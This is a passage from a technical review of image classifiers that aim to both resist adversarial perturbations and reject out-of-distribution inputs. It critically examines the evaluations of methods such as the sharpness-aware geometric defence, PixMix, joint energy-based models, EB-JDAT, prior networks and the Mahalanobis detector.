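The two figures in each cell come from the same network, unlike the results of the rotation experiments. However, Shao and colleagues attacked both the known and the unknown images, and they give no AUROC for the defended network on clean unknown images. The results therefore do not show whether the defended network can reject clean out-of-distribution inputs, as unified robustness requires.

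Unknown images have no correct label among the known classes, so the attack on them used the network's own prediction as the label and tried to change it. If the network took a teapot for a ship, the attack made "ship" less likely. An attacker who wanted the teapot accepted would instead try to make some known class more likely. The attack may therefore have done little to test the rejection step, which would be consistent with the later finding that an attack on the detector cut the AUROC of the 2020 defence to 0.544.

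The best clue to how well the defended network rejects clean unknown images is a test with a weaker attack, in which Shao and colleagues made adversarial images for a different network and tried their defence on them. On CIFAR-10, the 2022 defence had an accuracy of 84.9% and an AUROC of 76.8% under this attack. An undefended network had an AUROC of 80.0% on clean images. The defended network might do better than 76.8% on clean images, but this test gives no reason to think that it rejects unknown ones better than an undefended network does.

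### What the rotation head adds here

Shao and colleagues removed parts of the 2022 defence to see what each contributes. These are results for CIFAR-10 under PGD, again with both known and unknown images altered:

| Parts of the network | Accuracy | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Encoder and classifier | 69.9% | 66.1% |
| with denoising | 70.0% | 69.9% |
| with denoising and rotation | 72.8% | 70.0% |
| with decoder | 68.9% | 67.3% |
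| with decoder and rotation | 72.1% | 67.0% |
| with decoder and denoising | 71.0% | 70.5% |
| with decoder, denoising and rotation | 73.1% | 71.7% |
| with all of these and the peer | 74.1% | 73.7% |

Adding rotation prediction raised accuracy by two to three points in each of the three comparisons, while AUROC changed by between −0.3 and +1.2 points. The denoising layers raised AUROC by three to five points and accuracy by a smaller amount. Results vary by several points with the choice of known classes, so the smallest differences may be due to chance.

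The rotation task therefore improves the features for classifying attacked images but does little for rejecting OOD inputs. This seems to conflict with the large OOD gains that Hendrycks and colleagues found. One likely reason is that their score used the rotation head's predictions directly, whereas OpenMax uses only the classifier's logits and features. Improving rejection probably requires using the rotation head after training as well.

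The peer's contribution is harder to interpret. When Shao and colleagues removed it and fed clean images into the main encoder along with the attacked ones, accuracy under PGD fell from 76.3% to 39.2% and AUROC from 74.4% to 56.1%. They conclude that it is hard for one encoder to denoise attacked images and process clean ones at the same time. But TRADES and HALO also train one network on both kinds of image without such a drop, so the problem may lie in how Shao and colleagues' network combines the two.

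### Two further tests of the open-set defence

The one-step results are not trustworthy, although they look better than those under PGD. On CIFAR-10, the 2022 defence was 93.4% accurate under a one-step attack, slightly above the 93.1% that an undefended network reached on clean images. On Tiny ImageNet, the corresponding figures were 81.2% and 56.8%.

Shao and colleagues had seen the same pattern in 2020 and suggested that adversarial training prevents overfitting when there are few training images. This could explain some of the difference, but a simpler explanation is that the network may have learned to predict the label from the perturbation. They trained and tested with the same one-step attack, which uses the true label to choose the direction of every change. Its budget was 0.3, or about 77/255 if pixel values run from 0 to 1. PGD took five steps of 0.01, a total change of at most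 about 13/255, and still reduced accuracy on Tiny ImageNet to 43.8%.

A second test is closer to the joint count that unified robustness requires, because it fixes a threshold and counts labels and rejections together. The known classes are the ten in CIFAR-10, and the unknown images are ImageNet photographs and scenes. The test uses the macro-averaged F1 score, which weights every class equally. A class's F1 is high only if the system finds most of that class's images and rarely assigns other images to it, so rejecting a cat image or labelling it "dog" lowers the score.

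An undefended network had an F1 score between 76% and 82% on clean images, and between 4% and 7% when PGD altered all of them. Adversarial training raised the score under attack to about 35%, the 2020 defence to between 44% and 47%, and the 2022 defence to between 58% and 67%. This large improvement again comes from one network. However, F1 combines wrong labels, rejected known images and accepted unknown ones into one number, and the unknown images were again attacked.

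### The sharpness-aware geometric defence

Many OOD detectors reject adversarial ID images as OOD. In *Sharpness-Aware Geometric Defense for Robust Out-Of-Distribution Detection*, Li, Chang and Chen (2025) aim to avoid these false alarms without using outliers, which is close to the repaired condition.

Their network arranges its features in two spaces. One is the surface of a sphere, where the training loss pulls images of the same class together and pushes the average directions of different classes apart. The other is hyperbolic space, which has much more room far from its centre than ordinary space and so suits branching categories such as animal, dog and terrier. The OOD score is the distance from an image's features to those of its $k$-th nearest training image. A large distance marks the image as unfamiliar.

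Adversarial training can make the loss change abruptly when the network's weights change slightly, which makes training harder. Li and colleagues therefore look for weights in a flatter region:

$$\min_\theta\ \max_{\|v\|\le\rho}L(\theta+v),\qquad v\approx\rho\,\frac{\nabla_\theta L(\theta)}{\|\nabla_\theta L(\theta)\|}$$

Unlike PGD, which alters an image's pixels, $v$ alters the network's weights. Each training step moves the weights a distance ρ in the direction that raises the loss most, computes the gradient there, and uses it to update the original weights. Suppose two sets of weights both have a loss of 0.5, but a small change raises the loss to 0.6 for the first and 2 for the second. The method steers training toward the first. The version used here also follows the curvature of the two feature spaces.

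They train on images from an attack called Jitter instead of PGD. Jitter rescales the logits, adds random noise to the network's output, and moves that output as far as possible from the correct answer. Once the predicted label changes, it shrinks the perturbation so the image stays close to the known classes.

The table gives FPR95 and then AUROC for CIFAR-10, as percentages averaged over six OOD datasets. The attacks altered both ID and OOD images by up to 8/255.

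| Method | No attack | PGD, 10 steps | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same two-space network, ordinary training | 21.6 / 96.1 | 82.5 / 72.0 | – |
| ATOM | 23.6 / 88.2 | 66.1 / 72.6 | – |
| ATD | 27.5 / 94.2 | 57.0 / 79.6 | 48.0 / 83.9 |
| Sharpness-aware geometric defence | 22.5 / 95.8 | 28.7 / 94.7 | 32.2 / 93.0 |

The results on clean images are the most relevant to unified robustness. Adversarial training usually makes a network worse at rejecting clean OOD images, but here it raised FPR95 by only 0.9 points and lowered AUROC by only 0.3 points compared with ordinary training. The defence also rejects clean OOD images better than ATD, which trains on outliers. On CIFAR-100 the defence did less well, with a clean FPR95 of 50.9% and an AUROC of 87.3%, but it still beat ATD's 63.0% and 82.9%.

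The defence is probably weaker than the results under attack suggest. Li and colleagues took their main attacks from the TorchAttacks toolbox, whose standard versions try to change the label, which may not affect a distance score much. On CIFAR-100, PGD even raised the defence's AUROC from 87.3% to 88.1%. ATD also did better under AutoAttack than under ten steps of PGD, although AutoAttack is the stronger attack on labels.

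Earlier tests support this suspicion. When other researchers attacked the detector directly and altered both ID and OOD images, ATOM's AUROC was below 7%, compared with 72.6% in the tests by Li and colleagues. Those tests give good evidence that an ordinary attack on the label does not set off false alarms, but not that an attacker trying to cause a false alarm would fail.

Their main results also don't include robust accuracy. The training loss has a classification term, so the network can label images, but the tests measure only rejection. They do not show how often the network would label an attacked cat image "cat" once the system has accepted it.

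The missing figure matters because the network became much worse at rejecting clean images when Li and colleagues replaced Jitter with other attacks in training. With PGD, the usual choice, FPR95 on clean images rose from 22.5% to 86.6% and AUROC fell from 95.8% to 60.3%. The one-step attack gave even worse results. Jitter may simply be a better training attack for this purpose. But it also reduces its perturbations once they succeed, so the network may keep its ability to reject clean images partly because it has learned less robustness to attacks on the label. Measuring robust accuracy for both versions would settle the question.

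Removing adversarial training raised average FPR95 over clean images and five attacks from 27.7% to 73.4%. Removing the loss flattening raised it only to 32.4% and barely changed AUROC, so most of the protection comes from training on Jitter images.

### Pre-training on other classes

A network can also learn general features from a large dataset before it learns the classes it will be used for. In *Using Pre-Training Can Improve Model Robustness and Uncertainty*, Hendrycks, Lee and Mazeika (2019) adversarially trained a network on ImageNet's thousand classes, with the images shrunk to 32 by 32 pixels to match CIFAR. They then continued adversarial training on CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100 for just five passes through the data.

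At 8/255, this raised robust accuracy under PGD from 45.8% to 57.4% on CIFAR-10 and from 24.3% to 33.5% on CIFAR-100. Clean accuracy hardly changed. The gain required pre-training with untargeted attacks, which try to cause any wrong label. Pre-training on clean images, or with attacks aimed at a particular wrong label, gave no substantial robustness.

Much of the robustness carried over from ImageNet to CIFAR-10. When Hendrycks and colleagues froze the pre-trained features and adversarially trained only the last layer on CIFAR-10, robust accuracy was 46.6%, slightly above full adversarial training from scratch. They also removed 153 ImageNet classes related to CIFAR-10 from the pre-training data, and robust accuracy fell by only about one point, so the benefit does not depend on extra images from related classes.

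The OOD results come from separate, narrower networks, and Hendrycks and colleagues don't mention attacks when describing how they trained them. Pre-training raised AUROC with softmax confidence from 91.5% to 94.5% on CIFAR-10 and from 69.4% to 83.1% on CIFAR-100. With Tiny ImageNet as the known dataset, AUROC rose only from 71.8% to 73.9%. For that experiment, they removed Tiny ImageNet's 200 classes from the pre-training data. For the CIFAR experiments, they removed related classes only in additional checks, so part of the large gain on CIFAR-100 may come from the network learning some of the known classes during pre-training.

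As with rotation prediction, the survey's entry for this method combines the robust accuracy of one network with the AUROC of another. No result shows whether the adversarially pre-trained network rejects clean OOD images better than an ordinary adversarially trained one. The pre-trained network is a promising candidate because its features separate a thousand classes under attack, so they retain some of the information that a detector needs.

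Pre-training also counts as learning without outliers only in a loose sense. ImageNet contains teapots, so the network may have seen images labeled "teapot" during pre-training, though it never learned to treat them as unfamiliar. Pre-training doesn't require proof that the extra images contain no known classes, but it still requires a large and varied collection.

Vision-language models such as CLIP take pre-training much further. CLIP rejected clean near-OOD images well in Fort's tests, but he did not train it to withstand attacks. Such a model would need adversarial fine-tuning to become a candidate for unified robustness. Because the fine-tuning could worsen rejection, an evaluator would have to measure both robust accuracy and clean rejection afterward.

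### PixMix and RegMixup

PixMix and RegMixup change the training images without running an attack, so they need far less computation than PGD. In each round of mixing, PixMix picks a picture $m$, which is either a pattern such as a fractal or an altered copy of the training image itself, and combines it with the current image in one of two ways:

$$x\leftarrow a\,x+b\,m\qquad\text{or}\qquad x\leftarrow x^{a}\,m^{b}$$

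These formulas apply to each pixel value and leave out some rescaling. The weights $a$ and $b$ and the number of rounds are random. If a pixel has the value 0.8 in the photograph and 0.3 in the pattern, and the weights are 0.7 and 0.3, adding gives 0.65 and multiplying gives 0.60.

PixMix keeps the image's label throughout, so the network learns to classify a cat overlaid with a fractal as "cat". Outlier exposure would train the network to give low-confidence predictions on the fractal alone. Training with PixMix makes the network less sensitive to irrelevant detail, which may be why it helps the network withstand attacks as well as reject outliers.

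PixMix helps only a little against attacks, however. The survey reports an error of 82.1% at an attack budget of only 2/255, and an attacker with the usual budget of 8/255 could do at least as much damage. Even if the high AUROC comes from the same network, PixMix on its own rejects clean OOD images but makes the network only slightly more robust.

RegMixup builds on MixUp, which blends two training images and their labels in the same proportion:

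$$\bar x=c\,x_i+(1-c)\,x_j,\qquad \bar y=c\,y_i+(1-c)\,y_j$$

The share $c$ is random and lies between 0 and 1. MixUp trains on the blends in place of the original images. RegMixup keeps the ordinary loss on the original image and adds the loss on the blend, with a weight η:

$$-\log p_{y_i}(x_i)+\eta\Big[-c\log p_{y_i}(\bar x)-(1-c)\log p_{y_j}(\bar x)\Big]$$

For a blend of 60% cat and 40% ship, the second part of the loss is lowest when the network gives "cat" 60% and "ship" 40%. The first part still rewards full confidence in "cat" for a real cat image. So the network learns to be confident on images of known classes and less confident between them, where some unfamiliar images may fall.

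Keeping the first part could matter for rejection. In experiments by Krumpl and colleagues, plain MixUp made rejection much worse. Training only on blends does less to push a network toward high confidence on any image, so familiar and unfamiliar images may get similar scores.

The survey lists RegMixup as a unified method, but RegMixup's evaluation included no adversarial images, so the listing is supported for only one of the two required abilities, rejecting clean out-of-distribution inputs.

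### Removing hard images from the training set

Outlier exposure adds unfamiliar images to the training data. In *A Data-Centric Approach for Improving Adversarial Training*, Azizmalayeri, Zarei and colleagues (2023) instead removed the images that fit their labels worst. Some CIFAR-10 images are so unclear that people struggle to name the object, and others may have the wrong label. Adversarial training makes the problem worse because it trains the network to give the doubtful label to every altered version of the image within the budget.

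The method finds these images with a variation on softmax confidence:

1. Divide the training set into four parts.
2. Train a network on three parts and use it to score the images in the fourth. The score is the probability that the network gives to the image's own label.
3. Repeat this until every image has a score.
4. Remove the images with the lowest scores, and run adversarial training on the rest.

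Suppose a photograph of a cat has the label "ship", and the network gives it 95% for "cat" and 2% for "ship". An ordinary OOD detector would accept the photograph because its maximum softmax probability is 95%, but this method would remove it because it scores the photograph by the probability of its assigned label, which is 2%.

Removing 500 of the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images raised robust accuracy from 48.4% to 49.7% at 8/255, with almost no change in clean accuracy. On house-number images, removing 300 raised robust accuracy from 83.2% to 88.5%. A version that needs less compute leaves out the 100 lowest-scoring images after each pass through the data and scores all images again. It reached 49.7% on CIFAR-10 and 88.3% on house numbers.

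The improvement is less certain than it appears. Azizmalayeri and colleagues tried six different numbers of removed images and highlighted the best for each dataset. On CIFAR-10, removing 200 images lowered robust accuracy to 47.1%, although removing 100 or 300 raised it. On house numbers, removing 600 images gave 78.5%, ten points below the result for 300. Such a small change to the training set is unlikely to cause such a large difference by itself, so chance in training probably accounts for some of it. Repeated runs of ordinary adversarial training on CIFAR-10 had a standard deviation of 0.54 points, so a gain of 1.3 points is suggestive at best.

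The study relates to OOD detection because it treats hard training images as if they were out-of-distribution. In one experiment, Azizmalayeri and colleagues added 50 CIFAR-100 images from classes absent in CIFAR-10 to the CIFAR-10 training set, to show that a network can learn such images and that training should avoid them. If the survey's 80% detection rate comes from this experiment, it means that about 40 of these images were found in the training data, not that they were rejected at test time.

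## Do energy-based and Dirichlet models meet both demands?

A model that estimates how likely each image is could in principle meet both demands of unified robustness. If it is trained only on cats, ships and the other known classes, it should give a teapot a low likelihood, and the system could reject the teapot on that basis. Attacked images may also be unlikely. *Your Classifier is Secretly an Energy Based Model* (Grathwohl, Duvenaud and colleagues, 2019) points out that an image can differ very little from a real photograph and still lie in a region where the model had almost no training data, so mistakes there are unsurprising.

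But if the model assigns an attacked cat image a low likelihood, a likelihood threshold will reject it along with the teapot. To avoid this, the model must either keep the attacked image's likelihood high or move the image back to a likelier one before classifying it, and researchers have tried both.

### A likelihood hidden in the logits

Softmax depends only on the differences between logits, so their overall level is free to carry other information. Grathwohl and colleagues use it for likelihood. If $z_y(x)$ is the logit of class $y$ for image $x$, they define the joint probability of the image and the label as

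$$p(x,y)=\frac{e^{z_y(x)}}{Z}$$

where the constant $Z$ makes the probabilities of all possible images and labels add up to one. Summing over the classes gives the likelihood of the image alone:

$$p(x)=\frac{\sum_y e^{z_y(x)}}{Z}=\frac{e^{-E(x)}}{Z},\qquad E(x)=-\log\sum_y e^{z_y(x)}$$

$E$ is the energy, and a lower energy means a higher likelihood. Dividing $p(x,y)$ by $p(x)$ cancels $Z$ and leaves the ordinary softmax formula, so the class probabilities don't change. The result is a joint energy-based model (JEM).

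Suppose a classifier outputs logits of 6, 1 and 0 for one image and −3, −8 and −9 for another. Softmax gives the first class 99% for both images, but their energies are −6.0 and 3.0. This difference of 9 makes the first image $e^9$, or about 8,100, times as likely as the second under the model.

Nobody can compute $Z$, because it sums over every possible image, but it is the same for all images and doesn't affect their ranking. A detector can therefore use $-E(x)$ as its OOD score. *Revisiting Energy-Based Model for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Wu, Ye and colleagues, 2024) describes how to do this with an existing classifier, accepting an image if $-E(x)>\tau$. In an ordinary classifier this is only a rule of thumb, because adding 9 to every logit changes the energy but not the cross-entropy loss, so that loss doesn't directly tie low energy to likely images. Wu and colleagues add a short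 round of tuning that raises the energy of transformed training images, such as rotated or edge-filtered ones, and lowers the energy of the originals.

### Training by sampling

Grathwohl and colleagues instead train the likelihood itself. They split the joint probability into two parts, $\log p(x,y)=\log p(y\mid x)+\log p(x)$, and the first part is the usual cross-entropy. For the second, the loss on a training image is in effect

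$$E(x)-E(\hat x)$$

where $\hat x$ is a sample, an image drawn from the model's own distribution. Training lowers the energy of real photographs and raises that of the samples. Once the samples follow the same distribution as the photographs, the two effects cancel on average.

Langevin dynamics produces the samples:

1. Start from random noise or, 95% of the time, from an image saved in an earlier round.
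2. Compute the gradient of the energy with respect to each pixel value.
3. Move the pixels in the direction that lowers the energy, and add a little random noise.
4. Repeat, for 20 steps in all.

In symbols, with step size α and noise ξ,

$$x^{t+1}=x^{t}-\frac{\alpha}{2}\nabla_x E(x^{t})+\xi$$

The procedure resembles PGD, but it has no budget and includes noise. It would produce exact samples if it took infinitely many steps of shrinking size, with noise matched to the step size. Grathwohl and colleagues stop after 20 steps and use noise with a standard deviation of 0.01, when matching the step size would require about 1.4, so their samples are only approximate. When they trained on CIFAR-10, images early in the process almost always looked like frogs and those further along like cars, which would not happen with exact sampling.

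Training is unstable partly because the loss has no lower limit. If photographs have an energy of −6 and samples an energy of 3, the loss is −9. Doubling both energies lowers it to −18, although the network has learned nothing new. Useful learning happens only while the two sets of energies stay in the same range. Occasionally a saved image has a much higher energy than the rest. Its gradient is then orders of magnitude larger, and the network diverges.

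Clipping the gradients or energies did not fix this without harming the results. The team mostly restarted from a saved copy with a different random seed, or took more sampling steps. Each sampling step takes about as much computation as a whole iteration of ordinary training, so even 20 steps make training roughly twenty times slower.

### What the joint model achieves

On CIFAR-10, JEM was 92.9% accurate, compared with 95.8% for a standard Wide ResNet. Most of the gap comes from leaving out batch normalisation, a type of layer that rescales activations, since that change alone lowered accuracy to 93.6%.

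Rejecting clean OOD images by likelihood worked surprisingly badly. The table gives AUROC with CIFAR-10 as the known dataset.

| Network and score | House numbers | CIFAR-100 | Faces | Interpolated CIFAR-10 images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network, softmax confidence | 0.93 | 0.85 | 0.62 | 0.77 |
| JEM, likelihood | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.75 | 0.65 |
| JEM, softmax confidence | 0.89 | 0.87 | 0.79 | 0.75 |
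| JEM, gradient of the likelihood | 0.83 | 0.82 | 0.79 | 0.78 |

JEM's likelihood does worse than an ordinary network's softmax confidence on every set except faces. JEM's softmax confidence does better, but its advantage over the ordinary network also depends on faces. On the other three sets, it averages 0.84 and the ordinary network averages 0.85.

The last row uses a different score, which marks an image as familiar if its log-likelihood changes slowly when the pixels change. Grathwohl and colleagues reason that an image can have a high likelihood while nearly all the images around it have low ones, and that real photographs would rarely fall in such a region.

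Likelihood also seems to measure things other than familiarity. Among JEM's generated images, the 100 with the highest likelihood were all cars, and the likeliest images within each class showed a centred object on a white background. An unfamiliar object, such as a teapot, might therefore also score high if it were photographed that way. Other generative models can fail completely at detecting out-of-distribution images. Glow, which computes exact likelihoods, had an AUROC of 0.05 on house numbers, meaning that it nearly always assigned them a higher likelihood than photographs like those it was trained on.

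JEM can try to undo an attacker's changes by running a few Langevin steps on the incoming image before classifying it. Grathwohl and colleagues tested this on 300 test images, using a PGD attack that went through these steps. Accuracy under attack rose with the number of steps, up to the ten they tried, but for many attack budgets it stayed below that of adversarial training. *Your Classifier Can Do More* (Jiang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) later reported that the basic JEM had only 4.3% accuracy under AutoAttack, against 0% for an ordinary network.

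### Adding adversarial training

*Adversarial Training on Joint Energy Based Model for Robust Classification and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Lee, Yang and Oh, 2020) combines the two kinds of training. According to Karunanayake and colleagues, one part of the loss trains the energy with Langevin samples, and another is a KL-divergence term for robustness, much like the one in TRADES.

According to the survey, this hybrid reaches a robust accuracy of 52.4% under PGD on CIFAR-10 and an AUROC of 0.87 on house numbers. The robust accuracy is far above JEM's, but the AUROC is slightly below the 0.89 of JEM's softmax confidence and the 0.93 of the ordinary network. Adversarial training often lowers AUROC, and results on one OOD dataset are weak evidence that the energy part offsets this. Karunanayake and colleagues add that the tests covered only smaller datasets and that clean accuracy was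 slightly below the leading methods'.

Jiang and colleagues first measured how much an attack raises an image's energy. The average rise was 10.2 in an ordinary network, 5.9 in JEM and 1.5 in an adversarially trained network. Accuracy under PGD was 0.1%, 7.3% and 55.1% respectively. They conclude that robustness comes from keeping the energies of clean and attacked images close together. But part of this link may be automatic, because they plot the joint energy of an image and its label. This energy is minus the label's logit, and an attack on the label works by lowering that logit relative to the others.

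Their method, EB-JDAT, models clean images $x$, attacked images $\tilde x$ and labels $y$ jointly:

$$\log p(x,\tilde x,y)=\log p(y\mid\tilde x,x)+\log p(\tilde x\mid x)+\log p(x)$$

The first term on the right is robust classification, and the last is JEM's likelihood term, with Langevin sampling. The middle term is new, and they train it by solving

$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{\tilde x}\ \big(E(\tilde x\mid x)-E(x)\big)\Big]$$

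The inner part takes five steps, within a budget of 8/255, to find the altered image with the highest energy. The outer part then adjusts the weights to close the gap between that image's energy and the clean image's. Suppose the detector accepts images with an energy below −4, and a clean cat image has an energy of −6 while its worst altered version has −1. The detector rejects the altered image at first, but accepts it if training lowers its energy to −5. The repaired condition for unified robustness requires an OOD score to accept altered in-distribution images in this way.

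On CIFAR-10, EB-JDAT's best network had a clean accuracy of 90.39% and a robust accuracy of 66.30% under AutoAttack. The best of nine adversarial training methods on the same architecture reached a robust accuracy of 55.5%. (The paper's introduction gives EB-JDAT's AutoAttack accuracy as 68.76%, but its results table lists that number under 20-step PGD.) On CIFAR-100, EB-JDAT had a clean accuracy of 68.35% and a robust accuracy of 35.63%. RobustBench's leading CIFAR-10 network scores higher on both measures, but it relied on synthetic images, while EB-JDAT used no extra data and trained in 67 hours on one graphics card.

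Some of the robustness results call for caution. They come from a variant of the network with a robust accuracy of 64.6%. Of AutoAttack's four attacks, the one that searches for the smallest change left accuracy at 90.5%, no lower than on clean images, so it evidently failed. When Jiang and colleagues tested the network on adversarial images made on a different network, accuracy fell to 39.1%, well below 64.6%, although an attacker who cannot see the network should not do better than one who can. They do not give the budget for this test, but it was probably larger than 8/255, because the same images cut a TRADES network's accuracy to 22.6%, whereas direct PGD had left it at 56.1%. As expected, accuracy fell steadily as the budget grew, and many-step attacks did more damage than one-step attacks. It would also be useful to test the network against an attack designed for this defence.

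*Your Classifier Can Do More* (CVPR 2026) reports experiments on accuracy, robustness and the quality of generated images, but not on the rejection of unknown classes. Good results on rejection are far from certain, because the middle term lowers the energy all around each known image and only the Langevin samples raise it elsewhere. A standard OOD test on the trained network would show whether a teapot's energy stays above the threshold.

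### Replacing the sampler with PGD

A related method does without Langevin sampling. Yin, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Joint Discriminative-Generative Modeling via Dual Adversarial Training*, a paper they revised in January 2026, start from an outlier image and run PGD on it to lower its energy. For CIFAR-10 the outliers come from 80 Million Tiny Images, the collection that RATIO used. The network then learns to tell these altered outliers from real training images, with the loss

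$$-\log\sigma(-E(x))-\log\big(1-\sigma(-E(\hat x))\big),\qquad \sigma(a)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-a}}$$

and ordinary adversarial training supplies the classification part.

This loss removes the incentive to inflate the energies. It scales the gradient from each photograph by $1-\sigma(-E(x))$, which is 0.5 at an energy of 0 but only 0.002 at −6, so a photograph whose energy is already low barely changes the weights. In JEM the factor is 1 at every energy.

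In exchange, the model does not learn the full likelihood. Yin and colleagues show that the ideal solution assigns the same energy to every image that could come from the training distribution. The energy then indicates whether an image belongs to that distribution, but not how common it is. This could be an improvement for unified robustness, because a detector should not score cars above frogs when both are in the training distribution.

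The method closely resembles RATIO, except that it trains the network to give an attacked outlier a high energy instead of even class probabilities. This affects the choice of OOD score. For example, logits of −3, −8 and −9 have a high energy and a softmax confidence of 99%, so a softmax threshold could accept an outlier that an energy threshold would reject. Yin and colleagues say they designed their loss mainly to generate good images, and they describe RATIO's as aimed at OOD detection.

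### Does likelihood itself add robustness?

Jiang and colleagues removed terms from their loss to see what each contributes. The results below are for CIFAR-10. FID measures how far generated images are from real ones, and lower is better.

| Terms in the loss | Clean accuracy | AutoAttack | FID |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robust classification | 88.95% | 62.96% | 173.5 |
| with the energy gap | 89.84% | 64.69% | 42.6 |
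| with the energy gap and the likelihood of clean images | 90.37% | 64.61% | 39.7 |

The likelihood term barely changed robust accuracy, while closing the energy gap added 1.7 points. Robust accuracy in the first row, which Jiang and colleagues describe as standard adversarial training, is already well above the 50% to 56% that the rival methods reached, so most of the advantage over them must come from other parts of the training set-up.

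Results from two later variants of JEM, neither with adversarial training, also suggest that modeling the images better does not necessarily make a classifier more robust. The first variant had an FID of 37.1 and a robust accuracy of 41.1%. The second generated much better images, with an FID of 17.4, but its robust accuracy was 29.6%.

The clearest benefit of combining the two kinds of training is that each stabilizes the other. In the ablation, robust classification alone collapsed at the 41st pass through the data, while the versions with the energy gap did not. Yin and colleagues found that the gradients of the energy exploded under ordinary training but stayed bounded under adversarial training.

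So the evidence does not support the idea that likelihood alone meets both demands. Adversarial training accounts for almost all of the correct labels on attacked images. Energy is more plausible as a rejection score, since it uses information that softmax discards, but JEM's results show that a trained likelihood can still be worse than softmax confidence at rejecting out-of-distribution inputs.

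### Prior networks

Prior networks use the level of the logits in another way. In an ordinary classifier, shares of one third each could mean that an image is a blurry mixture of three known classes, or that the network has never seen anything like it. A prior network outputs a distribution over possible sets of shares, and its spread separates the two cases. Malinin and Gales (2019), in *Reverse KL-Divergence Training of Prior Networks*, use the Dirichlet distribution:

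$$p(\pi;\alpha)=\frac{\Gamma(\alpha_0)}{\prod_c\Gamma(\alpha_c)}\prod_c\pi_c^{\alpha_c-1},\qquad \alpha_c=e^{z_c},\quad \alpha_0=\sum_c\alpha_c$$

Here $\pi$ is a set of class shares and Γ is the gamma function, which extends the factorial. The average share of class $c$ is $\alpha_c/\alpha_0$, which is again the softmax. The sum $\alpha_0$, called the precision, measures how tightly the distribution clusters around that average. It equals $e^{-E(x)}$, so precision and energy can each be computed from the other.

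The OOD score is the entropy of the average shares minus the average entropy of the shares, where entropy measures how evenly the shares are spread over the classes. Malinin and Gales call this difference knowledge uncertainty. With three classes and every $\alpha_c$ equal to 100, the Dirichlet distribution is concentrated near shares of one third each, and the difference is 0.003. With every $\alpha_c$ equal to 1, all sets of shares are equally plausible and the difference is 0.27, although softmax confidence is 33% in both cases.

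Each training image has a target Dirichlet distribution. For a clean image of a known class, its concentration parameters are 101 for the right class and 1 for each of the others. For an outlier, they are all 1. Earlier prior networks minimised the forward KL divergence, from the target to the network's output. This goes wrong on ambiguous images. If similar images are labelled "cat" half the time and "dog" the other half, the combined target has two peaks, and the network's output spreads over both with low precision, as if the image were unfamiliar.

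Malinin and Gales reverse the divergence:

$$\mathrm{KL}\big(p(\pi\mid x;\theta)\,\|\,p(\pi\mid\beta)\big)$$

where β holds the target's parameters. The combined target then has the average of the two sets of parameters, 51 for "cat" and 51 for "dog", which keeps the precision high. On CIFAR-10, reversing the divergence lowered the classification error from 14.7% to 7.5%, slightly better than an ordinary network's 8.0%.

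With CIFAR-10 as the known dataset, these prior networks rejected clean OOD images well, with AUROCs of 98.2% on house numbers, 95.7% on scenes and 95.7% on Tiny ImageNet. An ensemble of five ordinary networks scored 89.5%, 93.2% and 90.3% respectively. The prior networks had trained with CIFAR-100 images as outliers, so they are a form of outlier exposure and share its weakness. When CIFAR-100 was the known dataset and Tiny ImageNet supplied the training outliers, their AUROC was 100.0% on scenes but only 57.8% on CIFAR-10, where the ensemble scored 76.5%.

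### Attacked images: classified and flagged

For the attack experiments, Malinin and Gales trained separate networks, using adversarial images in place of the outliers. The target for an attacked image ranks the correct class first by a small margin. The table below shows the targets for ten classes, using Malinin and Gales's example values. The first two rows describe the attack-trained networks, and the third describes the outlier-trained ones.

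| Image | Right class | Each other class | Average share of the right class | Knowledge uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean cat | 101 | 1 | 92% | 0.03 |
| Attacked cat | 2 | 1 | 18% | 0.34 |
| Outlier | – | 1 | – | 0.37 |

The network thus learns to label an attacked cat "cat" and to flag it as suspicious. A system that rejects flagged inputs will reject the cat, which is a failure under unified robustness. It could keep the label by ignoring the flag, but then it would have no way to reject out-of-distribution inputs such as teapots.

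Malinin and Gales tested the defence with an adaptive attack that tries to swap the probabilities of the two most likely classes and leave the rest unchanged, so that a confident "cat" becomes an equally confident "dog". The attacker could change each pixel value by up to 30 on the 0-to-255 scale. The survey's summary gives this budget ambiguously, as 30/128.

Malinin and Gales set the detector's threshold so that the share of successful attacks it misses equals the share of clean images it wrongly flags, and they report that shared error rate. The worst possible value is 50%. On CIFAR-10, the prior network's rate was 25% after 1,000 attack steps, while an ordinary network, an adversarially trained one and versions of both with random dropout all reached 50%. The improvement was smaller on CIFAR-100. A rate of 25% is still high for a working system, since a quarter of clean images would be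 flagged. Training used only one-step attacks, and Malinin and Gales claim only that successful attacks take more computation, not that none exist.

The survey lists an AUROC of 96.5% and an attack success of 25% for prior networks. The first number matches the average of the three CIFAR-10 results above, from networks trained on outliers, and the second comes from networks trained on attacked images. Training one network on both outliers and attacked images, with the targets in the table, would still not satisfy unified robustness, because the threshold would have to lie between 0.34 and 0.37 to accept attacked cats and reject teapots. Giving attacked cats the same target as clean ones would remove this conflict, but the method would then be adversarial training with outlier exposure and a Dirichlet output, a combination Malinin and Gales did not test.

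## Can a model refuse attacked inputs instead of classifying them?

Prior networks flag an attacked image of a cat as suspicious even when they label it correctly. Karunanayake and colleagues count this as unified robustness under their looser reading, in which one score separates clean images of known classes from everything else. The system then refuses the attacked cat along with the teapot. Against an attacker who knows the detector, a system that can refuse inputs seems to withstand perturbations only about twice as large as one that must classify them all, although refusing sounds much easier because the system need not work out what the attacked image shows.

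### The Mahalanobis method

Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, proposed the best-known shared score. It works on an already trained classifier and uses the features $f_\ell(x)$ that the network computes at layer $\ell$:

1. Run the training images through the network and average the features of each class $c$. This gives a class mean $\mu_{\ell,c}$.
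2. Subtract the class mean from each training image's features, and compute one covariance matrix $\Sigma_\ell$ from all the differences. It describes how widely the features usually spread in each direction, and all classes share it.
3. For a new image, measure the squared distance to each class mean in units of that spread. The layer's score is minus the smallest of these:

$$M_\ell(x)=\max_c\,-\big(f_\ell(x)-\mu_{\ell,c}\big)^{\!\top}\Sigma_\ell^{-1}\big(f_\ell(x)-\mu_{\ell,c}\big)$$

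4. Alter the image slightly in the direction that raises this score, and compute the score again. This step usually widened the gap between familiar and unfamiliar images.
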